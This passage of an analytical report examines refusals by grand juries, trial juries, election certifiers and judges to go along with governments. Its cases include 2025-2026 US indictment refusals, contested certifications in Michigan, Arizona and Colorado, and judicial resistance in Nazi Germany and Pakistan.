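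The best-known refusal came in February 2026, when a grand jury declined to indict six Democratic members of Congress over their video about illegal orders. Trump had called the video seditious and punishable by death, according to Axios' *Dems slam Trump admin after grand jury refuses to indict lawmakers*. NBC reported that no grand juror voted for the indictment. If that is right, replacing a few of the jurors would not have changed the result.

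On 27 October 2026, another Washington grand jury refused to indict Cassidy Hutchinson, a former White House aide. She had told Congress in 2022 that Trump tried to join the crowd at the Capitol on 6 January 2021 and grabbed at the steering wheel of his car when the Secret Service refused to take him. *Grand jury refuses to indict former White House aide Cassidy Hutchinson* (Richer and Tucker, 2026) reports that the driver contradicted her about the steering wheel but confirmed that Trump had insisted on going. Hutchinson had testified that she was repeating what a security official told her. A grand juror could have followed the judge's instructions exactly and found no probable cause that she lied.

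Three days later, a grand jury in the same city refused to indict someone prosecutors accused of voting in two places in 2024, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ humiliated as grand jury rejects another indictment* (2026), which relays a New York Times report. The published count was still at least 18 in September, and adding these two October cases gives a total of at least 20.

Grand juries give no reasons, so their motives are debatable. Zelinsky and Reiser, a former prosecutor and a former public defender, suggest that earlier grand juries approved almost everything partly because they trusted prosecutors to be fair. Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, sees the grand jury as a protection that goes unnoticed until a government abuses its power. Another possible motive is partisanship, since Trump won less than 7% of Washington's vote in 2024 and jurors there may be quick to doubt his appointees.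 The Justice Department has avoided attacking jurors, telling The Washington Times (2026) that it respects their role "as impartial arbiters of evidence" and would not be deterred.

### Refusals that stay secret

Salky could confirm grand jury refusals to indict, known as "no bills", in only three of the 94 federal court districts: Washington, eastern Virginia and northern Illinois. Grand jurors probably refused elsewhere too. News reports described repeated refusals in Los Angeles, where prosecutors brought at least 38 felony cases over protests in June 2025 and reportedly won only seven indictments, but no court docket there confirms any of the refusals. When defence lawyers in two Los Angeles cases said a grand jury had refused, prosecutors denied it in one and would neither confirm nor deny it in the other.

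The reporting rules explain much of this. Grand jurors must return an indictment in open court, so approvals leave a public record. If they refuse, the federal rules require a report to a magistrate judge only when a charge is already pending, and that report is normally not public. Salky learned of two refusals only because a judge mentioned them in an order in an unrelated case.

The refusal to indict the six lawmakers became public because somebody told journalists. Three weeks later, Chief Judge James Boasberg ordered that every no bill in Washington be reported to a magistrate judge, whether or not the person already faces a charge. The federal court in northern Illinois has also adopted a reporting rule, and the one in Massachusetts has proposed one. In September 2026, the watchdog group CREW (2026) asked the committee that drafts the federal rules for a national reporting requirement.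 It argued that people may otherwise face repeated grand jury investigations without knowing it, and that anonymised totals would help Congress with oversight.

Disclosure also affects how much a refusal can achieve. A no bill can alert other citizens, as in the coordination models, only if it is public. If it stays secret, prosecutors may even be able to try again without the suspect or the next grand jury learning that the first had refused.

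### The Sydney Reid case

On 22 July 2025, federal officers were collecting two men from the Washington jail for immigration detention when Sydney Reid walked up and began to film. According to the complaint, she got between the officers and the second man, struggled when an officer pushed her against a wall, and shoved an FBI agent's hand against the concrete, cutting it. Prosecutors charged her the next day with assaulting or impeding a federal officer, which is a felony carrying up to eight years in prison if it involves physical contact.

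At a hearing on 20 August, Magistrate Judge Michael Harvey found probable cause that Reid had broken the law. A grand jury applies the same standard and normally indicts before a judge has to hold such a hearing. But prosecutors asked grand jurors three times to indict Reid, and the jurors refused each time.

The third refusal was public by 25 August, the last day prosecutors could indict her. That day they charged her instead with a misdemeanour, a less serious crime that does not need a grand jury's approval, which reduced her maximum sentence from eight years to one. In mid-October a trial jury acquitted her in under two hours.

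If each presentation had an independent 50% chance of success, the chance of three refusals in a row would be only one in eight. The refusals more likely had a common cause, either weak evidence or a widely shared view of the prosecution. Harvey's finding makes weak evidence less likely to be the whole explanation, but judges and grand jurors can honestly disagree about how much evidence is enough.

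Reid was still arrested and tried, but the grand jurors reduced what the government could do to her. Prosecutors then had to convince a trial jury unanimously, beyond reasonable doubt, that she was guilty of a misdemeanour. Not every lesser charge carries that protection. Federal defendants generally have no right to a jury when the maximum sentence is six months or less, so a judge alone could have tried her on a charge at that level.

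### How prosecutors worked round refusals

Prosecutors may also respond to a refusal by trying another grand jury. Zelinsky and Reiser cite reports that a senior Justice Department official told prosecutors to "simply impanel new grand juries" when one refused. Under the department's manual, this requires the approval of the chief federal prosecutor in the district. Zelinsky and Reiser think repeated attempts also violate the Fifth Amendment, because a right to independent review means little if prosecutors can keep choosing the reviewers. But in United States v. Thompson (1920) the Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to go to another grand jury after a refusal, and the ban on a second trial does not apply because no trial has begun.

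Prosecutors who try again after a grand jury refuses to indict have had mixed results. In one Washington gun case, a second grand jury indicted a man named Wilson after the first refused, but Just Security's *Federal Criminal Cases Dismissed in the District of Columbia* (2026) records that the case was dismissed the following April. After a judge threw out an indictment of Letitia James, the attorney general of New York, because the prosecutor's appointment was invalid, two grand juries in a row refused to indict her again in December 2025.

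After a federal grand jury in Washington refused to indict Kevontae Stewart on a gun charge, prosecutors obtained an indictment from a grand jury of the city's local court. A magistrate judge would not accept it, but Chief Judge James Boasberg overruled him, citing Washington's special legal status. Prosecutors there can now seek federal indictments from local grand juries as well as federal ones.

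In Chicago, prosecutors influenced grand jurors to get an indictment against protesters known as the Broadview Six. A grand jury refused to charge the protesters, and prosecutors cut a second presentation short. At the third, in October 2025, the prosecutor vouched for the case, excused a grand juror who disagreed and talked to jurors outside the room. The jurors indicted, though the transcript shows that one of them had called the case "a crock", with an expletive. After a judge ordered prosecutors to hand over unredacted transcripts, the government dropped every charge in May 2026. More than 1,000 other grand jury presentations in the district are reportedly under review.

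Secrecy hid this conduct for months, and it came out only because a judge persisted. A panel of judges in Wyoming likewise threw out nine indictments in May 2026 because the chief prosecutor had called the defendants murderers in front of the grand jury. Both cases show that someone who controls what jurors hear can win their approval without choosing the jurors, and that courts can undo that approval.

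In October 2026 prosecutors tried to bypass the grand jury when they charged James Comey, the former FBI director, with crimes involving national defence information. They filed an information, the same kind of charging document used against Zenger. A federal felony defendant can agree to be charged this way, usually as part of a plea deal, but Comey had not. The government had already tried twice to prosecute him.

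The dispute was over whether prosecutors had met a ten-year deadline. They filed an information on 5 October, the last day, and said that this kept the limit from running out. Goldsmith (2026), in *DOJ's Third Effort to Get Comey Is Another Loser*, replies that Congress allowed ten years only for an indictment. Vance (2026), in *Another Really Bad Day in Court for Trump*, adds that the general five-year limit mentions both indictments and informations, which suggests that Congress left informations out of the ten-year limit on purpose. Experts interviewed for Law360's *DOJ's New Comey Case May Get Stuck In Procedural Weeds* called it an open legal question. Winning on this point would only give prosecutors more time, since they still need a grand jury's approval or Comey's consent to try him.

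Later that month prosecutors accused two former FBI officials of lying to Congress. They filed a criminal complaint, a preliminary charge that a judge reviews and that prosecutors normally use when they need to arrest someone quickly. Magistrate Judge Zia Faruqui dismissed it for lack of probable cause on 2 November, one day before the midterm elections. He said that prosecutors were plainly avoiding a grand jury, according to Associated Press' *Judge cites 'weaponization' in tossing charges for ex-FBI agents accused of lying* (2026). Prosecutors could still seek an indictment, and The Dispute Index's *Floris and Benavides* (2026) reported in mid-November that the department was weighing its options.

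None of these routes let the government try someone for a felony without either a grand jury's vote or the defendant's consent, but several let it do harm before that vote or without one. An accusation just before an election makes news even if the case collapses a week later. Another Washington judge, Sparkle Sooknanan, found that prosecutors had been charging people in the local court and keeping them in custody while deciding whether to bring federal charges. Someone held this way could spend weeks in custody before a grand jury refused to indict.

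Prosecutors may have less freedom to choose a friendlier district. The Constitution generally requires a federal trial in the state and district where the crime happened, so a grand jury in Texas cannot easily charge a protester in Washington. Prosecutors can more easily use a distant grand jury to demand documents. In July 2026 a judge in California blocked a Texas grand jury's demand for a hospital's patient records. He found that the Justice Department had withdrawn an earlier, nearly identical demand and gone through the Texas grand jury to get a court it expected to be more sympathetic.

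### Acquittals in the immigration cases

Trial juries refused to convict more often than grand juries refused to charge. Salky lists 13 jury trials for assaulting or impeding immigration agents, brought in the first year of Trump's second term and decided by March 2026. Juries acquitted in ten of them. Across all federal trials, the acquittal rate was 17.3% in the 2022 fiscal year and 12.1% in the year to March 2025. If each of the 13 juries had independently had a 17.3% chance of acquitting, the probability of ten or more acquittals would have been about four in a million.

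Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but there are others besides nullification. Prosecutors normally drop weak cases before trial, and in these cases they had orders to pursue the most serious charge they could readily prove. Juries acquitted every protester on the list and convicted three of the other defendants. They also acquitted five people whom agents had been trying to arrest or had just arrested, including one whom the government accused of driving his truck into several of its vehicles.

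Sean Dunn's trial probably came closest to nullification. He threw a sandwich at a federal officer in Washington and told the police, "I did it. I threw a sandwich." A grand jury refused to approve a felony charge, and in November a trial jury acquitted him of a misdemeanour. But the statute requires a forcible assault, and jurors may have doubted that throwing a sandwich was one.

The 13 trials also cover only a small share of the cases. By July 2026 federal prosecutors had brought more than 550 charges of this kind in connection with protests or immigration enforcement, according to a New York Times analysis that Just Security summarises. At least 213 had ended in dismissal, withdrawal or acquittal, and in 65 cases prosecutors had dropped or reduced the charge before the deadline for an indictment. Some of those 65 may be further cases in which a grand jury refused to indict. Almost all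 of the government's convictions came from guilty pleas, so no trial jury had the chance to refuse to convict.

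## Case reports of election officials who refuse to certify

American courts can force election officials to approve a count, though they cannot force jurors to convict. Certification officially declares an election count complete and final, and until 2020 it was an uneventful formality almost everywhere in the United States. Since then, dozens of local officials have refused to certify results or threatened to, according to Protect Democracy's *Election Certification Processes and Guardrails* (2026), and all of those attempts have failed.

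### From the precinct to the state

When the polls close, workers in each precinct, the smallest voting district, add up the votes, and the state publishes unofficial totals that night. Over the next week or two, local officials conduct the canvass, in which they check the totals, resolve unclear ballots and decide whether to count each provisional ballot, which is one cast by a person whose eligibility was in doubt. They must then sign the result by a legal deadline. This completes the process for a county office, but for a statewide office the county sends its figures to state officials, who add up the county totals and certify the winner.

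In *Certification and Non-Discretion*, Miller and Wilder (2024) explain how little officials may examine when they certify results. In an Iowa case from 1858, a county board was allowed to determine whether a precinct had written "fifty-three" or "forty-three", but it could not have investigated whether someone had bought those votes. A candidate who suspects fraud has to go to a court or another tribunal that hears election disputes.

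Certification is therefore a ministerial duty, which courts enforce through an order called a writ of mandamus. State election officials and candidates can usually ask for one, and in some states any voter can. An official who defies the order risks punishment for contempt, and in many states the judge may appoint someone else to certify. Protect Democracy knows of no official who has defied such an order. In Michigan and Colorado, state officials can take over a county's certification without going to court. These officials clearly do not meet the condition for leverage that requires them to be hard to replace.

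State legislatures took away the discretion after officials had used it to decide elections. In New York in 1792, a canvassing committee threw out every ballot from Otsego County because the sheriff who delivered them had an expired commission. The committee split along party lines, and its decision made George Clinton governor instead of John Jay. A 1799 law limited the committee to adding up local totals. In 1876, Florida's state board rejected enough ballots to move both the presidential and governor's races from the Democrats to the Republicans. Florida later limited its board to adding up totals too.

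### Refusals to certify sound counts

The election board of Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit, has four members. On 17 November 2020 its two Republicans voted against certifying, citing discrepancies in the number of postal ballots. They changed their votes within two hours, after a Democratic colleague proposed asking the state for an audit. Donald Trump phoned one of them that evening. Two days later both said they wanted to withdraw their votes to certify, but the secretary of state's office said they had no legal way to do so.

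On Michigan's state board, one Republican abstained and the other, Aaron Van Langevelde, voted to certify. His party did not nominate him for another term. In 2022 Michigan's voters amended the state constitution to define certification as a "ministerial, clerical, nondiscretionary duty" (quoted in Protect Democracy's separate guide to the state, 2026).

In June 2022 the commissioners of Otero County, New Mexico, refused to certify about 7,300 primary votes because they distrusted the voting machines. The secretary of state asked the state supreme court for a writ of mandamus, which the court granted a day later. Two of the three commissioners then complied. The third, Couy Griffin, voted no and said he was relying only on "my gut feeling and my own intuition", not on evidence or facts.

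Cochise County, Arizona, came closer to having its votes left out of the state count. After the November 2022 election, two Republican supervisors outvoted a Democrat and refused to certify, saying they doubted whether the voting machines had proper approval. One of them later conceded that the refusal was a protest against the election in Maricopa County, where ballot printers had malfunctioned. State officials had to begin their own canvass by 8 December, with or without Cochise's 47,000 votes. Leaving those votes out would have hurt the supervisors' party, because the county leaned Republican and was part of a close congressional race. On 1 December a judge ordered the board to certify, and it did so 90 minutes later.

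A grand jury indicted both supervisors a year later on charges of conspiracy and interfering with an election officer. Peggy Judd pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour in October 2024. Her sentence was 90 days of unsupervised probation and a fine of at most $500, according to Axios' *Cochise Supervisor Judd takes plea deal in case over delayed 2022 election* (2024). Her colleague Tom Crosby was still awaiting trial then, Newsday reported. A month later Judd voted to certify the 2024 election, and Votebeat's *As Cochise County certifies election, Peggy Judd looks back at the vote* (2024) suggests the plea deal left her little choice. The sentence was light, but facing felony charges for nearly a year probably deterred other officials more than the fine did.

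Most refusals cost the state very little time. The table combines cases from Miller and Wilder with one, Delta County, from Voting Rights Lab.

| County and election | Time lost | What ended the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Wayne, Michigan, November 2020 | Under two hours | Two members changed their votes |
| Otero, New Mexico, June 2022 | About four days | Order from the state supreme court |
| Esmeralda, Nevada, June 2022 | One day | Commissioners counted all 317 ballots by hand |
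| Berks, Fayette and Lancaster, Pennsylvania, primary of 2022 | About two months | Court order |
| Luzerne, Pennsylvania, November 2022 | Two days | A candidate's lawsuit and calls to polling officials |
| Cochise, Arizona, November 2022 | Three days | Court order |
| Delta, Michigan, May 2024 | Three days | Reminder from the state election director |

The three Pennsylvania counties held out longest, and they had an arguable legal case. They left out postal ballots that had arrived on time in envelopes without a handwritten date. A state court ordered them in August to include those ballots, but a week before the November election Pennsylvania's supreme court stopped counties from counting undated ballots. Officials can evidently delay a count for much longer when they have an arguable reading of the law than when they rely on a theory about voting machines.

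### Georgia's attempt to restore discretion

In August 2024, Georgia's State Election Board tried to change county officials' duty to certify. One new rule required them to make a "reasonable inquiry" before certifying. Truthout's *Refusing to Certify Elections Isn't About Fairness. It's Aimed at Sowing Doubt* points out that the rule did not define or limit this inquiry. A county board that disliked a result could have kept inquiring past the deadline.

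The courts stopped this before the presidential election. Julie Adams, a member of the election board in Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta, had sued for a ruling that she could decline to certify results. On 14 October a judge held that local officials "must certify and must do so by a time certain". Two days later another judge struck down the new rules, and in June 2025 the Georgia Supreme Court agreed that the State Election Board had no power to make the rules on certification.

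### The midterms of 2026

After the elections of 3 November 2026, Republican members of the canvass boards in six Colorado counties (Arapahoe, Boulder, Douglas, El Paso, Gunnison and Jefferson) refused to sign. A Colorado board needs signatures from only a majority of its members, according to Robinson (2026) in *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results*, so the refusals were only recorded protests. The secretary of state certified the statewide results on 27 November, and nobody had to go to court. Board members in the state had also refused in 2023 and 2024, according to Hausmann (2026) in *Local Colorado officials won’t certify midterms, showing denialism’s hold on GOP*.

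David Brown, the Republican who refused in Boulder, said he had no evidence of wrongdoing. He complained that the board could review an audit of the count but not the software, the signature checks or the handling of ballots, even though signing implies confidence in all of it. When similar concerns were raised in Arapahoe County, the election director there replied that they were outside the board's job. The director is right about the law, but Brown's complaint has some merit, because someone with a ministerial duty vouches for much less than the public may assume.

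The election board in Lucas County, Ohio, which includes Toledo, certified a result that put a Republican 40 votes ahead in a race for the state legislature. The narrow margin triggered a recount. While preparing for it, workers found that they had left out 2,567 early votes after rebuilding a database, according to Associated Press' *U.S. election board in Ohio county with missing votes certifies updated results* (2026). On 4 December the board unanimously certified new totals with the Democrat in front. No board member had refused to certify the wrong result, and the error might have gone unnoticed if the Republican's lead had been too large to trigger a recount.

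Opponents of a count can also sue, but then they need evidence. A county Republican party in Texas asked a federal court to block certification unless officials counted every paper ballot by hand. The judge, a Trump appointee, dismissed the case on 24 November and called the party's hacking claims "speculation layered on speculation" (Rivas, 2026, *Trump-appointed judge tosses Texas GOP lawsuit seeking to block election certification*).

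### Refusals to approve false results

In February 1986 Ferdinand Marcos, who had ruled the Philippines for two decades, ran for re-election against Corazon Aquino. Two days after the vote, about thirty computer operators walked out of the election commission's counting centre in Manila in front of foreign reporters. They said the totals on the public tally board did not match what their computers showed. The operators had no sign-off role. The power to declare a winner belonged to the legislature, which proclaimed Marcos on 15 February. A week later the defence minister and a senior general rebelled, huge crowds protected them from Marcos's troops, and on 25 February he fled.

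The walkout didn't delay the false result. By walking out, though, operators who had seen the numbers told Filipinos and foreign governments that the count was rigged. A citizens' group had also published its own count with Aquino ahead, and the Catholic bishops had condemned the election as fraudulent, so how much the operators added is guesswork.

In the Gambia in December 2016, the chair of the election commission, Alieu Momar Njai, announced that President Yahya Jammeh had lost to Adama Barrow after 22 years in power. Jammeh conceded on television. The commission then corrected an error in adding up the votes, which cut Barrow's lead from about 51,000 to about 19,000, and Jammeh cited the correction in rejecting the election. Soldiers took over the commission's offices. Njai stood by the result and soon fled to Senegal. Jammeh left only in January, after West African governments sent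 in troops. Njai could not have removed Jammeh, but his declaration gave those governments a winner to recognise.

On 2 January 2021, Trump phoned Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's secretary of state, and asked him to "find 11,780 votes", one more than Joe Biden's margin in the state. He also suggested that Raffensperger was taking a criminal risk by not acting. Georgia had by then counted its presidential ballots three times, once by hand, and Raffensperger had certified the result. He refused Trump's request, and The Washington Post published a recording of the call the next day. A few months later, Georgia's legislature removed him as chair of the State Election Board, the body that wrote the "reasonable inquiry" rule in 2024.

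### Kenya's divided commission

Kenya's election commission split over the presidential result in August 2022, and each side claimed to be defending the true count. The chair, Wafula Chebukati, declared that William Ruto had won with 50.49% of the vote. Four of the seven commissioners disowned the result minutes before he announced it, calling the last stage of the count opaque. Chebukati said that the four had wanted him to adjust the figures to force another vote.

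The evidence favours Chebukati. The commission had put the result forms from more than 46,000 polling stations online, and outsiders who added them up got much the same totals. The four complained that the published percentages added up to 100.01%, and said the extra 0.01% represented about 142,000 votes. But 0.01% was about 1,400 votes, and it came from rounding. In September the Supreme Court unanimously upheld Ruto's win and found that the four had offered no proof that anyone had altered the result.

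By the following spring, three of the four commissioners had resigned, and Ruto had removed the fourth after a tribunal found against her. He would have had reason to want them gone whether or not their accusation was true, so their departure isn't evidence for or against it. If the commission had not published the polling station forms, the public would have had only the commissioners' word and their chair's to compare.

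### The Electoral Count Reform Act

Trump's last chance to stay in office was Congress's count of the states' electoral votes on 6 January 2021, over which Vice President Mike Pence presided. Trump wanted Pence to reject some of the votes, but Pence refused. The 1887 law governing the count was vague enough for Trump's lawyers to argue that Pence had that power.

Congress responded as New York had in 1799. The Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022 makes the vice president's role purely ceremonial. An objection to a state's votes now needs the support of a fifth of the members of each chamber, up from one member of each. States must certify their presidential electors by the 36th day after the election, and candidates can get a quick ruling from a panel of federal judges. If a court orders a correction to a state's certificate in time, the corrected certificate replaces the original.

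A vice president now has no legal basis for rejecting a state's votes, whether they are genuine or suspected to be false, and must rely on the courts to have caught any false ones. The fixed date, which fell on 11 December in 2024, also makes delay more dangerous. All Voting is Local's *State Certification Guidelines* (2024) warned that a county could cause trouble by holding up its results for even a few days.

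The act covers only presidential elections. Before the 2026 midterms, some people worried about 3 January 2027, when the new House of Representatives meets and the clerk of the old House calls the roll of elected members. In *Can the Midterms Be 'Stolen' On Jan. 3?*, Roberts (2026) writes that panic about a "rogue clerk" is probably unwarranted, though the risk deserves attention.

### Why the two kinds of refusal end differently

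In all the American cases, officials who refused to certify a sound count lost quickly. They were easy to replace or outvote, and judges could see from the returns what the officials had to sign. The refusals in Manila and Banjul helped stop the ruler by exposing a false claim to people who had the numbers or the weapons to act on it.

Public exposure can also fail to overturn a result. After Venezuela's election in July 2024, Juan Carlos Delpino, one of the five members of the electoral council, said publicly that he had seen no evidence for Nicolás Maduro's declared victory. The opposition had already published tally sheets from most of the voting machines, which showed Maduro losing heavily. The army stayed loyal to Maduro, and he began a new term the following January.

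Raffensperger's case fits the pattern less well. His refusal would have mattered even if nobody had recorded the call, because Trump needed someone with legal authority over the count to change it and had no easy way to replace him. The ministerial duty that defeated the Cochise supervisors also helped Raffensperger. It obliged him to report the votes as counted, so he could refuse Trump by following the law.

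That protection depends on where the fraud happens and who runs the courts. If someone stuffs ballot boxes in the precincts, the returns will look regular, and a county official who knows about it still has a duty to sign. The official can alert the candidates and give evidence if they contest the result. Judges controlled by a ruler can use mandamus to force an honest official to certify a rigged count.

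The two sets of cases are also hard to compare because they reach the public in different ways. American boards vote in open meetings, so most refusals to certify a sound count leave a record. An official who approves a false result has good reason to keep quiet, and most who sign under pressure never say that they did. Samuel Kivuitu, who chaired Kenya's commission in 2007, was an exception. He declared the president re-elected, then told reporters a few days later that he did not know whether the president had won. A ruler who chose the whole commission may never have to ask for a false result, which is one argument for drawing polling staff by lot. The famous refusals therefore don't show how often officials refuse.

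## Historical and statistical studies of judges who resist the executive

County boards that refused to certify an election gave way because they obeyed the courts. A judge who rules against a president or a general can't count on the same obedience. Some judges must first decide whether to apply a law they think is wicked.

### The choices open to a judge

In *Justice Accused* (1975), the American legal scholar Robert Cover studied judges before the Civil War who opposed slavery but had to decide cases under the fugitive slave laws. He described four choices for a judge whose conscience conflicts with the law: apply the law, refuse openly, resign, or cheat. Butler's *When Judges Lie (and When They Should)* describes cheating as pretending that the law supports the outcome the judge wants.

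Most judges who opposed slavery still applied the fugitive slave laws. In 1859 Joseph Swan, the chief justice of Ohio, voted in a 3–2 decision to keep the convicted Oberlin rescuers in jail, though he admitted he might have sheltered a frightened fugitive who asked him for help. But in 1854 Wisconsin's highest court ruled the Fugitive Slave Act unconstitutional and freed Sherman Booth, an editor who had helped a man escape. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1859, and federal officers arrested Booth again the next year.

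According to *Are Judges Bound to Enforce Unjust Laws?*, Wendell Phillips and most other abolitionists thought that antislavery judges should resign, but Lysander Spooner wanted them to stay and decide cases justly whatever the law said. Spooner's plan does more for the person on trial, at least until a higher court reverses the ruling. Resignation has more force when a whole court does it. Norway's Supreme Court judges resigned in December 1940 in protest at the German occupiers' claim to unchecked legal power, and Graver, in *Why Adolf Hitler Spared the Judges*, writes that people praised this as a call to resist.

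Cover thought judges had more discretion than they admitted, because they help shape the law they apply. The historian Genovese, in *The Political Foundations of Justice*, replied that the northern courts were too weak to settle the question of slavery. The South treated enforcement of the Fugitive Slave Act as a test of northern intentions, so judges who refused to enforce it would have pushed the country towards a war that the North was not yet willing to fight. Other reviewers doubted that these judges hated slavery as much as Cover believed. If they didn't, their claim to have no choice may have been an excuse.

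A judge who rejects a law as unjust must be right about what is unjust. Levinson and Graber point out in *Justice Accused at 45* (2022) that the legal elite of the 1960s tended to share the liberal values of affluent, educated Americans, and that decent people now disagree about the morality of abortion.

Butler argues that judges cheat far more often than they admit. Such cases are hard to count because cheating works only while it stays hidden. Graver describes how a judge and an administrator at an SS court in occupied Norway destroyed a file so that Berlin could not retry a defendant and have him executed, then reported it lost in the post. In Denmark, the chief German military judge inflated the number of death sentences in his reports to Berlin to avoid having to impose more. Both stories rest on accounts German judges gave after the war, when they had good reason to present themselves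 as resisters.

### Lothar Kreyssig and the asylum killings

In 1940 Lothar Kreyssig was a guardianship judge in the German town of Brandenburg, responsible for people the courts had declared mentally incompetent. Gruchmann (1984), in *Ein unbequemer Amtsrichter im Dritten Reich*, reconstructs his case from his personnel file. Kreyssig discovered that officials were secretly taking patients from a local asylum to Hartheim, in Austria, and killing them there. On 8 July he wrote to the president of the regional court in Berlin that he had a duty to stand up for the law. He refused to withdraw the letter, and the president passed it to the justice minister.

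Roland Freisler, a senior official at the ministry, met Kreyssig twice but could not give him a legal basis for the killings, because the programme was secret even from the ministry. Kreyssig then wrote to several asylums and forbade them to move any ward of his court without his consent. He also filed a murder complaint against Philipp Bouhler, the Nazi official whom Freisler had named as responsible, but never heard back from the prosecutors.

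With his letters to the asylums, Kreyssig was trying to create a sign-off role for himself that had little legal basis. He had conceded in July that a guardianship judge's statutory duties did not extend this far. On 13 November the minister, Franz Gürtner, offered to let him withdraw the ban on the grounds that the law did not require his consent. Gürtner also showed him a copy of Hitler's written authorisation and told him that anyone who did not accept the Führer's will as a source of law could not remain a judge. Kreyssig refused to withdraw the ban and asked to retire. He went on leave that December and retired on a full pension in July 1942.

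His efforts were "all to no avail", according to T4-Denkmal's *Jurists*. They stayed inside the government, so they could not alert anyone outside it. In August 1941, three weeks after a Catholic bishop denounced the killings from the pulpit, Hitler suspended the gassings of patients, but staff went on killing patients by other means. Historians disagree about how much the sermon influenced the suspension.

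JUSTICE, a legal journal, quotes the view that Kreyssig was the only judge who refused to serve the Nazi regime from the bench, and that early retirement was the worst such a judge had to fear. The German Resistance Memorial Center's *Lothar Kreyssig* also describes him as standing alone. Graver found other judges who defied the regime, though none so openly or for so long. In 1941 Willi Seidel, a judge in Berlin, ruled in favor of about 500 Jews whom the city's food office had fined for trying to claim a coffee ration. The authorities reprimanded him and moved him to civil cases, which ended his exemption from military service, so a judge could face worse than early retirement.

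The most inclusive list of judges who resisted has just over 500 names, or about 3% of the more than 15,000 who served. The authorities began only five cases to remove judges between 1932 and 1941. They could be tolerant partly because few judges resisted and partly because the police could bypass a ruling. In 1938 a court let the dissident pastor Martin Niemöller off with a fine, and the Gestapo sent him to a concentration camp anyway. Kreyssig's treatment is a poor guide to what other judges risked. He owned a farm and had superiors who respected him, and Gruchmann finds it hard to explain why the Gestapo never arrested him.

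### Pakistan's lawyers' movement

Judges in Pakistan had much more outside support. On 9 March 2007 the country's military ruler, General Pervez Musharraf, summoned Chief Justice Iftikhar Chaudhry and pressed him to resign. Chaudhry's court had blocked the sale of a state steel company and was asking the security services about missing people. He refused, so Musharraf suspended him. Lawyers across the country boycotted the courts and marched. When Chaudhry drove from Islamabad to Lahore in May, large crowds slowed the trip from a few hours to about a day. The Supreme Court reinstated him in July.

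On 3 November, while that court was considering whether Musharraf could lawfully serve another term as president, he declared an emergency and required judges to take a new oath. About 60 higher-court judges refused to take it or were not invited to, and police confined Chaudhry to his house. Within weeks, judges who had taken the oath, together with new appointees, dismissed the challenges to Musharraf's re-election. The mass refusal did not stop him because he could still find enough judges to fill a court.

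The lawyers kept protesting. Musharraf's allies lost the election of February 2008, and he resigned in August. The new president, Asif Ali Zardari, delayed Chaudhry's return until March 2009, when lawyers and the opposition leader Nawaz Sharif set out on a march to Islamabad. The government gave in before they arrived, reportedly on the army chief's advice. The judges' refusal had given the movement its cause, but they got their jobs back only because protesters, a rival party and eventually the army pressured the government.

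The restored court used its power freely. In 2012 it convicted Prime Minister Yousaf Raza Gilani of contempt for refusing to ask the Swiss authorities to reopen a corruption case against Zardari. It then disqualified Gilani from office.

Parliament later curbed the court by amending the constitution. The 26th Amendment, passed in October 2024, moved constitutional cases to special benches chosen by a commission on which judges no longer had a majority. A year later, the 27th Amendment replaced those benches with a separate Federal Constitutional Court. It also took away the Supreme Court's power to open cases on its own initiative and removed "Pakistan" from its name, according to Bar and Bench's *Why two judges of Pakistan’s Supreme Court have resigned in protest*. The two judges' resignations did not stop the new court from opening. One of them, Mansoor Ali Shah, wrote that the amendment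 "subjugates the judiciary to executive control", as The Wire's *Pakistan swears in new Federal Constitutional Court* reports. Ul Huda (2025), in *Pakistan dispatch*, reports that they called the constitution a mere "shadow".

In November 2026 the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, called the result of Pakistan's 26th and 27th constitutional amendments "systemic judicial capture" (Pakistan Link, *ICJ Report Sees 'Judicial Capture' in Pakistan after 26th, 27th Constitutional Amendments*, 2026). It accepted that the old Supreme Court had encroached on Parliament's role but did not think this justified the changes. The government says it wanted to check such overreach and reduce the backlog of cases, and the law minister argues that bar associations had long asked for a court like the new Federal Constitutional Court (Malik, *Law minister defends creation of FCC*,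 2026). The new court decided 8,735 cases in its first year (Radio Pakistan, *Federal Constitutional Court completes first year, decides 8,735 cases*, 2026), but nearly 56,000 cases were still pending before the two top courts in September (Malik, *FCC fails to reduce top courts' combined pendency*, 2026).

Musharraf gave the lawyers a clear violation to protest and one man to defend. It is harder to rally a crowd against an amendment that moves cases from one court to another, especially when Parliament has voted for it.

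### Who carries out a ruling

Judges depend on other people to carry out their rulings, but some rulings need more help than others. A judge who refuses a warrant or dismisses a charge withholds something the government needs, whereas an order to free a prisoner takes effect only if a jailer obeys it.

A US judge can hold an official who disobeys a court order in contempt. Civil contempt uses fines or jail to force the official to comply, and criminal contempt punishes past disobedience. The judge must normally ask the Justice Department to prosecute criminal contempt, and can appoint another lawyer if it declines. The president can then pardon the offender. US marshals usually make any arrests. Federal law requires them to enforce court orders, but they belong to the Justice Department, and the president appoints the chief marshal of each district.

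Nicholas Parrillo examined contempt proceedings against federal agencies in *The Endgame of Administrative Law* (2018). Judges sometimes found agencies in contempt, but higher courts almost always blocked the fines and jail terms. Parrillo thinks the contempt findings still had some effect, because officials and their lawyers dreaded the shame.

Ex parte Merryman (1861) showed the limits of a court's contempt power. In May of that year, soldiers arrested John Merryman, a Maryland farmer whom they suspected of helping to destroy railway bridges, and held him at Fort McHenry in Baltimore. President Lincoln had authorised the army to suspend habeas corpus, the right to have a judge review one's detention. Chief Justice Roger Taney ordered the general in command to bring Merryman to court. The general sent an aide to refuse. Taney then ordered a marshal to seize the general for contempt, but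 the guards would not let the marshal into the fort.

Taney conceded that the marshal could not overcome the garrison. He wrote an opinion saying that only Congress could suspend habeas corpus and had a copy sent to Lincoln, who did not obey it. The army handed Merryman over to the civil authorities that July. A grand jury indicted him for treason, but he never stood trial. Taney was badly placed to win public support. Four years earlier he had written the Dred Scott decision, which denied that Black Americans could be citizens, and many northerners thought he sympathised with the South.

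### Quashed subpoenas and disobeyed orders since 2025

American judges have recently had more success blocking grand jury subpoenas, which are demands for documents or testimony. Prosecutors can issue them without showing probable cause, and a recipient who objects that the material is irrelevant must show that there is "no reasonable possibility" that it matters to the investigation. Despite that test, Just Security counts at least 16 grand jury subpoenas in Donald Trump's second term that judges blocked or prosecutors withdrew. Twelve went to perceived opponents of Trump or his policies.

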